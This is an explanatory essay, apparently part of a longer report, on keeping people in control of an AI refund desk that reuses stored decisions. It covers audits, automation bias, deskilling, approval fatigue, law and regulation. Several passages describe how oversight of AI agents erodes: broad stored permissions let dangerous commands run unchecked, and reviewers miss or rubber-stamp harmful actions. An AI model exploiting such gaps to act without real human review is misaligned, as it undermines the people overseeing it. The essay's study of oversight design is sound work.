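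A human auditor who reads only the record faces the same limit. A member of staff who sees only the customer's message and a tracking page marked "delivered" will approve the locker refund, just as the system did. Some audits must therefore include new evidence, such as a call to the courier. Suppose ten locker requests a day go wrong and staff audit 1% of decisions. An audit will reach one of these requests every ten days on average. If staff call the courier in only one audit out of nine, they will take an average of 90 days to discover the problem, and the desk will have paid about 900 wrong refunds by then. They would find it sooner if they saved their calls for requests where the customer's message contradicts the tracking page.

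## Do people stay in control when most cases are settled without them?

The retailer's staff can override any refund and remove any stored decision, but these powers are useful only if staff notice when something is wrong. They may stop noticing because they accept the system's answer too readily, because errors have become rare, because they are out of practice, or because they approve so many requests that they no longer read them.

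### Accepting the system's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag.

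*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated, so the drop may be different with a real product.

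At the refund desk, nobody sees a suggestion for the 900 requests that the system settles alone. Automation bias can still affect the 100 escalated requests if the screen shows staff the closest stored decision. If that decision is wrong for 30 of them and staff accept it for ten of those, the system stores ten wrong decisions a day, each marked as made by a person, and can reuse them all.

People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted wrong advice, and automation bias rates were only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. But the experiment did not test whether people overlooked problems that the AI had failed to flag.

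Staff could decide escalated requests before seeing the system's suggestion, as in a blind audit. According to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), this reduces over-reliance, but people trust and like such designs less, so the retailer can expect some resistance.

### Errors that have become rare

If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks nine a day will come across an error about once every 11 days. Psychologists have long known that people doing visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

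An experiment with a coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, is closer to the refund desk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's agent, which asked permission before it acted. Once in each session, a request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

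The testers risked none of their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of boredom. Some of the decline may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly got through more requests.

Even so, a low catch rate would make audits much less effective. If auditors checked 1% of reuses at random and recognised only 13.6% of errors, a wrong stored decision would last for about 735 reuses on average and cost about £22,000. If they recognised every error, it would last for 100 reuses and cost about £3,000.

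The retailer could plant errors so that auditors see them more often. One planted error a day among the nine real audits would raise the share of wrong decisions they see from 1% to about 11%. But planting errors might also make auditors too quick to call a correct decision wrong, so the retailer would need to track both missed errors and false alarms.

### Loss of practice

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer.

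Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before it arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

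The study does not establish that the AI caused the decline. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the patients may have differed. Zhou (2025), who reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which could make a large difference.

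A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before using the AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but the improvement did not clearly last.

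The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention on days without the AI, rather than losing their skill.

In both studies, doctors still examined every patient. Refund staff stop seeing most routine requests, so they lose more practice on routine cases than the doctors did, but they may gain practice on difficult ones. When ten people shared 1,000 requests a day, each decided about ten difficult ones. One person who handles all 100 escalated requests decides ten times as many.

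The retailer loses more than its remaining employee does. If a fault forced it to switch off the case store, it would need ten trained people the next morning but have only one, so a manager might keep a faulty store running. Neither colonoscopy study measured this kind of loss.

### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses *approval fatigue* to mean that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

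Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar effect in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. For each of 400 reviewers, they compared the first tenth of reviews with the last. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

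Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. But they didn't measure the code's quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and less to comment on. Settling the question would require knowing how many bad changes the reviewers approved.

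Anthropic's figures are also ambiguous. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be right. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

These reviewers and users at least see each item before it takes effect. The closest equivalent at the refund desk would be a manager who must confirm every large refund. The system issues the other refunds without anyone's confirmation.

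### "Don't ask again"

Coding agents often let users store an approval. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can allow it once or choose not to be asked again. A stored approval is very like a resolved case, because the software applies it to later commands that match a pattern. The pattern serves the same purpose as the refund desk's similarity threshold.

Suppose a user lets the agent run a Python script that tests a program, then stores a rule allowing any command that starts with "python". The rule covers every Python script the agent writes later, including one that deletes the user's files, even though the user only considered the test script.

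Even a rule for one exact command can be too broad, because a script it runs can change while the command stays the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper finds that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both).

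The toaster refund carried the same risk, because the system never opened the tracking record.

Broad permissions are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests.

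A stored approval may not reflect what the user wanted. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue, so software should not treat them as a stable preference. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. The refund desk needs a similar option for approvals, so that staff can mark a goodwill refund as applying to one customer only.

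Anthropic's automatic mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, limits some of these risks. It ignores stored rules that would let the agent run any code, and sends the commands they would have allowed to an automated check. Commands allowed by narrower rules still run without that check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

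### Does reviewing less mean reviewing better?

A retailer could argue that staff who see fewer requests can examine each one properly. Christiano's proposal for a human in the counterfactual loop depends on this. Having staff review every request may also achieve little. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Green's argument that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Anthropic's experiment supports this view, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

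But people do not always review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

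The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action. In the rules group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked, so automatic permission was not the main cause. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, though Yan did not test this. Participants reported high control in all the designs Yan tested, so these reports are poor evidence of actual control.

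More time per case may not help either if people start from the system's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge an AI's answers to difficult questions in fields such as surgery and contract law. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. A refund auditor given more time could likewise use it to find reasons to agree with the system.

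How visible the errors are largely determines whether it is better to check every case quickly or a few cases carefully. Suppose a system handles 900 refunds a day and reuses one wrong decision in 40 of them. If staff glance at every refund and have a 5% chance of spotting the error each time, they will find it after 20 reuses on average, or half a day. If they audit 1% of refunds and always recognise the error, they will need 100 reuses on average, or two and a half days. Glancing at every refund for five seconds would take 75 minutes a day, and the nine audits would take 45 minutes.

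So the quick look is better for errors visible at a glance, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But a wrong refund for a late delivery looks just like a correct one until somebody opens the tracking record, so staff could miss the mistake however many times they glance at it.

To know whether staff review better when they have fewer cases, the retailer has to measure what share of wrong decisions they catch. It can plant errors and compare the share caught on busy and quiet days. If staff catch no more of them when they have fewer requests, the extra time is not improving their checks. The retailer can also compare how often staff overrule wrong suggestions and correct ones. Someone who accepts both equally often is adding nothing, even if most suggestions are right. Beck and colleagues suggest looking for people who accept or reject every suggestion, but warn that this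 may not change the underlying bias.

Loss of skill should be tested separately, by having staff regularly decide some routine requests without help. Some of the planted errors should be visible only in the tracking record. Otherwise, staff could score well by glancing at the customer's message and still miss the errors that the system is most likely to repeat.

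## Who should hold which powers, and what does the law require?

Measuring how many errors staff catch is useful only if somebody can act on the result. At the refund desk, the retailer has to decide who can do what to a stored decision, from when a staff member makes it until the system stops using it.

### Six powers over a stored decision

| Power | Who could hold it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
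| Admit a decision to the store | The member of staff who decided the request | Records the reason and the evidence checked |
| Set how far it reaches | The manager responsible for refund policy | Staff can narrow the reach but not widen it |
| Challenge it | Any member of staff, auditor or affected customer | Somebody must answer within a fixed time |
| Audit its use | A person who did not make the decision and does not report to the policy manager | Cannot choose the random sample |
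| Overrule or retract it | A named decision owner | Gives reasons and corrects past outcomes |
| Stop all reuse | Whoever is in charge of the desk that day | Restarting needs the policy manager and an auditor to agree |

Deciding a request and adding the decision to the store of reusable cases are separate acts. To keep goodwill refunds from becoming precedents, the software should treat each decision as applying to one customer until the person who made it chooses otherwise. The system should not have the power to add its own decisions to the store.

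The policy manager can limit how widely the system reuses a decision by setting an expiry date and a maximum amount, as well as the similarity threshold. The maximum amount ensures that the system never applies the refund decision for a £30 kettle to a £900 television, however similar the two messages are.

A challenge needs to take effect immediately, or the system will keep using the decision while the complaint waits. But if 40 requests a day match that decision and each takes staff five minutes to handle, pausing it adds 3 hours 20 minutes of work a day. The retailer could let one challenge from staff pause a decision, but require several successful appeals before customers' challenges can do the same.

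*Retraction* goes further than overruling, because the retailer also corrects the outcomes the decision has already produced. It would pay customers it had wrongly refused, but it might not ask for money back from those it had wrongly paid.

A manager with too few trained staff may hesitate to stop all reuse. The power to do so becomes practical if the software can hold requests for a few days instead of sending them all to staff at once, and if the retailer has arranged for extra staff in advance.

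### Why the powers should be divided

Suppose one manager holds all six powers and earns a bonus for reducing staff hours. The manager can lower the threshold, shorten the audits and dismiss the challenges, and nobody else will see the effect on errors. An honest manager can do similar damage by mistake. If they wrongly believe that sale items can't be returned, they will admit a wrong refusal for reuse, approve it in an audit and reject the customer's challenge.

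The EU has a comparable division of work for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not apply to a retailer's refund desk, but an auditor there also needs adequate resources, because an auditor who cannot access the courier's records, or has no time to read them, has little power.

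Dividing powers can also slow corrections. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta's software alerted engineers to the problem, but the image stayed in the bank. The retailer can reduce this risk by letting many people restrict reuse and few extend it. Any single auditor could pause a decision, but only the decision owner could resume it.

A small retailer that cannot spare six people can have two employees audit each other's decisions and a manager outside the refund desk settle their disagreements. One employee working alone cannot provide an independent check.

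The power to change the store matters most for the person who answers for its errors. Suppose an auditor finds a wrong decision but can only reverse the individual refund and send a request to the software team, which takes ten days to act. At 40 matches a day, the retailer pays another 400 wrong refunds in that time, worth £12,000. If the job description makes the auditor responsible for accurate refunds, the retailer can blame the auditor for losses that only the software team could have stopped. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

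The remedy is to let the auditor pause the decision, or to hold the person who controls the store responsible for the delay. A better dashboard would not give the auditor the power to pause the decision or make that person responsible.

### Three arrangements for review

The retailer can choose between three levels of human review:

- *Full review.* A person decides every request, and the store serves only as a reference.
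- *Escalated-only review.* People decide the requests that match no stored decision, and nobody checks the rest.
- *Escalation with audits.* People decide the escalated requests, check a random sample of the others, and periodically decide old precedents again.

Their costs differ greatly. Suppose a decision takes five minutes, the desk relies on 4,500 precedents, and each employee works eight hours a day. Staff decide the 500 most-used precedents again every 90 days and the other 4,000 once a year, which comes to about 17 a day. Suppose also that five decisions a day reach their tenth reuse and get a second opinion, and that two challenges a day need 15 minutes each. The daily budget for escalation with audits is then:

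| Work | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated requests | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Random audits | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Call to the courier for one audit | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Planted error | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Precedents due for re-decision | 17 | 5 | 85 |
| Second opinions at the tenth reuse | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Challenges and retractions | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **705** |

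The total is 11.75 hours, or about one and a half full-time employees. The extra checks add 41% to the 8.3 hours needed for escalated-only review, but the total is only 14% of the 83.3 hours needed for full review. The budget leaves out breaks, training and days when many precedents expire together, so the retailer should plan for at least two people. It would need two anyway to ensure that nobody audits their own decisions.

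The extra 3.4 hours cost about £51 a day if staff cost £15 an hour. Preventing two wrong £30 refunds a day would cover that cost.

Full review would cost a further £1,074 a day. To recover that, it would have to prevent 36 wrong £30 refunds a day, so at least 4% of the 900 reused decisions would have to be wrong. If 1% are wrong, full review recovers its cost only when the average error costs more than about £120. These figures assume reviewers catch every error, so the true break-even points are higher.

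### Matching review to the stakes

Reviewing only escalated cases suits decisions where even repeated errors would cost little. Suppose a retailer's service desk gives a £1 voucher to customers whose parcels arrive a day late, and it stores one decision that grants the voucher wrongly. Over a year, that error costs £52 if the decision is reused once a week and £14,600 if it is reused 40 times a day. The retailer should therefore judge the stakes by the total loss a stored decision could cause for as long as it is in use, and cap the total each decision can pay out before a person reviews it again.

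Escalation with audits suits ordinary refunds because the retailer can afford a single error, though not repeated ones, and can usually correct errors afterwards. It can audit more expensive requests more often, which brings them closer to full review.

Decisions that do serious or lasting harm, such as closing an account over suspected fraud, need full review. Staff should decide these cases before they see the suggestion from the stored cases. If ten such cases arrive each day and take 20 minutes each, the retailer needs another 3.3 hours of staff time a day, far less than it would take to review all 1,000 requests.

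### Why accuracy does not determine the workload

Two equally accurate AI systems can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a person.

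They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The reliability of the system and its reviewers together is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the system settles alone, $a$ is its accuracy on those cases, and $a_h$ is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. A system qualified only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence bound on $R$ was at least 76%.

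GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when they worked alone. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better. The formula implies that it was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, which would take eight hours even at five minutes each.

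At the refund desk, the similarity score serves the same purpose as the stated confidence. The retailer could therefore save more staff time by finding a score that separates right matches from wrong ones than by making the stored decisions slightly more accurate.

The share of cases that need review depends on the reliability target and on which thresholds are available. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in only 33.9%, because the threshold chosen for Qwen gave much higher reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues think it is fairer to compare systems across several targets.

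No human reviewers took part in the experiment, so the researchers assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. GPT-5.4's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if they were right 67.7% of the time. Real reviewers might fall below 80.5%, since the cases sent to them are probably harder than average and they may accept the system's answer too readily.

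A retailer should also leave a margin when it sets a threshold. GLM-5.2 needed human review of only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed to qualify because 375 cases were too few to show that its true reliability was at least 76%. Across the targets tested, 95% of thresholds chosen with a 5-percentage-point margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without one.

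Chatrath and colleagues say a system needs retesting after a material change to the agent, its tools or the cases it handles. A case store changes every day. The retailer can't repeat a full test after each of the 100 decisions staff make, but it can use each month's 270 random audits to check whether the current threshold still works.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan, and controlling safety components. Refunds are not on the list, so the rules below probably do not apply to the refund desk. They would apply if the retailer used a similar store of past cases to reject job applicants in the EU.

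A high-risk AI system is still high-risk when a person oversees it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system by its intended purpose and treat human oversight as one of the requirements that high-risk systems must meet. An employer could not avoid the rules by having someone approve each rejection of a job applicant.

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can be both.

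The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

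### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect and address unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
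- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These abilities correspond closely to the powers to audit and to stop all reuse, but less closely to the power to retract a stored decision. Article 14 requires that a person be able to reverse an output, but a wrong stored decision can produce the same output again. The duty to let people "address" unexpected behaviour could also require access to the store, though this is not explicit in the article. An employer that let staff reverse individual rejections but not remove the stored decision behind them might satisfy the wording about overriding outputs and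 still repeat the mistake.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that deployers must assign competent human oversight. Article 26 of the Act also requires the people assigned to have the necessary training, authority and support. An auditor who must wait ten days for the software team arguably lacks that authority.

### Does adding a case count as learning?

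Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A case store that copies a decision about a kettle to a toaster, saves the result and then copies it to a lamp contains such a loop. Whether the rule applies depends on whether adding a case counts as learning.

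The Act does not define the phrase, but Article 3 defines training data as data used for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". If learning means fitting parameters, a case store does not learn, because the model's parameters stay the same. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) support this narrow reading in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, where they take the rule to cover *online learning*, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive.

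Other parts of the law suggest a wider meaning. Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe the related idea of adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, so that it may give different results for the same inputs. The refund desk's results change in this way. It would have sent the toaster request to a person before staff decided the kettle case, but it paid the refund afterwards. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a person who edits an ordinary database can also change its results for the same inputs.

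The word "automatically" may help separate the cases. A system that stores and reuses its own decisions changes its behaviour without a person's involvement, which is the danger that the rule on feedback loops addresses. It makes sense to treat such a system as one that continues to learn. The argument is weaker if a person must approve every addition, because the system then can't change on its own.

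Whether a system that stores cases counts as learning online may matter less in practice than it seems. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address feedback loops even in systems that do not learn online, because Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life. Either way, a provider can remove the most direct loop by keeping the system's own decisions out of the store, although selective feedback can still distort the store's contents.

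### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a *conformity assessment*. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

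Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider of a case store should therefore describe how the store will grow, including who can add cases, how closely a new case must match, and which test results would stop an addition. This helps even if adding cases does not count as learning, because the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

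Changes to the similarity threshold or to human review may matter as much as changes to the stored cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that lowers the shortlist cut-off in software for ranking job applicants. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. Lowering a similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 could have the same effect. CERRE also suggests that the Commission's guidelines should cover changes to human oversight. A company that went from reviewing every case to reviewing only escalated ones might then need a new assessment, even if the stored cases stayed the same.

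These are proposals, and the EU was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote in June 2026. The definition of substantial modification matters to companies that buy their software, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

A planned change to one system can also cause problems in others that use its output. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a separate alarm system uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. An update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may then work less well because its developers tested it with the old estimates. A retailer would face the same problem if its fraud screen counted refunds and the refund desk began paying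 more of them. The plan for a case store should therefore name the other systems that use its decisions.

### Change control plans for medical devices

American law has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

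The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device include a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change fails the planned tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a diagnostic aid that, like Aletheia, stores and reuses clinicians' corrections. Its plan could allow corrections for one disease, require two specialists to approve each correction, and require the manufacturer to test every weekly batch on 500 patients' records. If the updated device missed more cases of the disease than before, the manufacturer would discard the batch.

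This would give up some of the speed that makes a case store attractive, because a correction would wait for the weekly test instead of affecting the next patient. The device could still show the clinician the untested correction as a note, without using it to settle a case.

A plan to store whatever clinicians decide would be harder to justify. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and nobody can specify in advance what future clinicians will correct. But the manufacturer can limit the kinds of correction and how widely each one applies, just as the policy manager can at the refund desk.

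A plan also needs a way to remove cases. If a specialist finds that a stored correction is dangerous, it should not stay in use until the next weekly test. The manufacturer could plan to remove such corrections immediately, have the device return the affected cases to clinicians, and use the weekly test only for additions.

### Does an earlier human decision count as human involvement?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply to the refund desk even though the high-risk rules probably don't. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give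 their point of view and contest the decision.

Refusing a £30 refund may be too minor to qualify, although a customer could argue that it denies them a legal right. Closing an account is more likely to qualify because it can end a contract.

Suppose staff close one customer's account after she claims five lost parcels in a month, and the system then closes a second customer's account because his record looks similar. The retailer might argue that the second closure was not solely automated, because it copied a human judgement about nearly identical facts.

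This argument is weak. The employee considered the first customer's parcels, explanation and history, but never saw the second customer's. She also could not change the decision about him, because she did not know it was being made. Software alone judged that the two customers were alike, and that judgement determined the outcome. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

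If an earlier decision about someone else counted as human involvement, Article 22 would also apply to very few automated decisions. Almost all of them depend on some human judgement, because people write the rules in ordinary software and label the examples that train many models.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The court looked at what determined the outcome, even though a separate company took the final step. The case did not concern stored human decisions, so it does not directly settle whether reusing them counts as automated decision-making.

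British law, which would apply to the retailer's UK customers, is clearer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision". It is hard to see how an employee who had never heard of the second customer took part in the decision about him. The Act permits more automated decisions than Article 22 does, but it requires safeguards for significant ones, including the chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

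Random audits would not change the legal position of most customers. If staff check 1% of account closures a day later, they have taken no part in the other 99%, and they have reviewed the 1% only after the system acted. The retailer therefore needs either a person who decides each closure or a valid exception with a real route of appeal. An appeal reviewer who only compares the customer with the same stored case would repeat the system's work, so the reviewer should look at the customer's own evidence and have the power to reopen the account and pause the stored decision that closed it.
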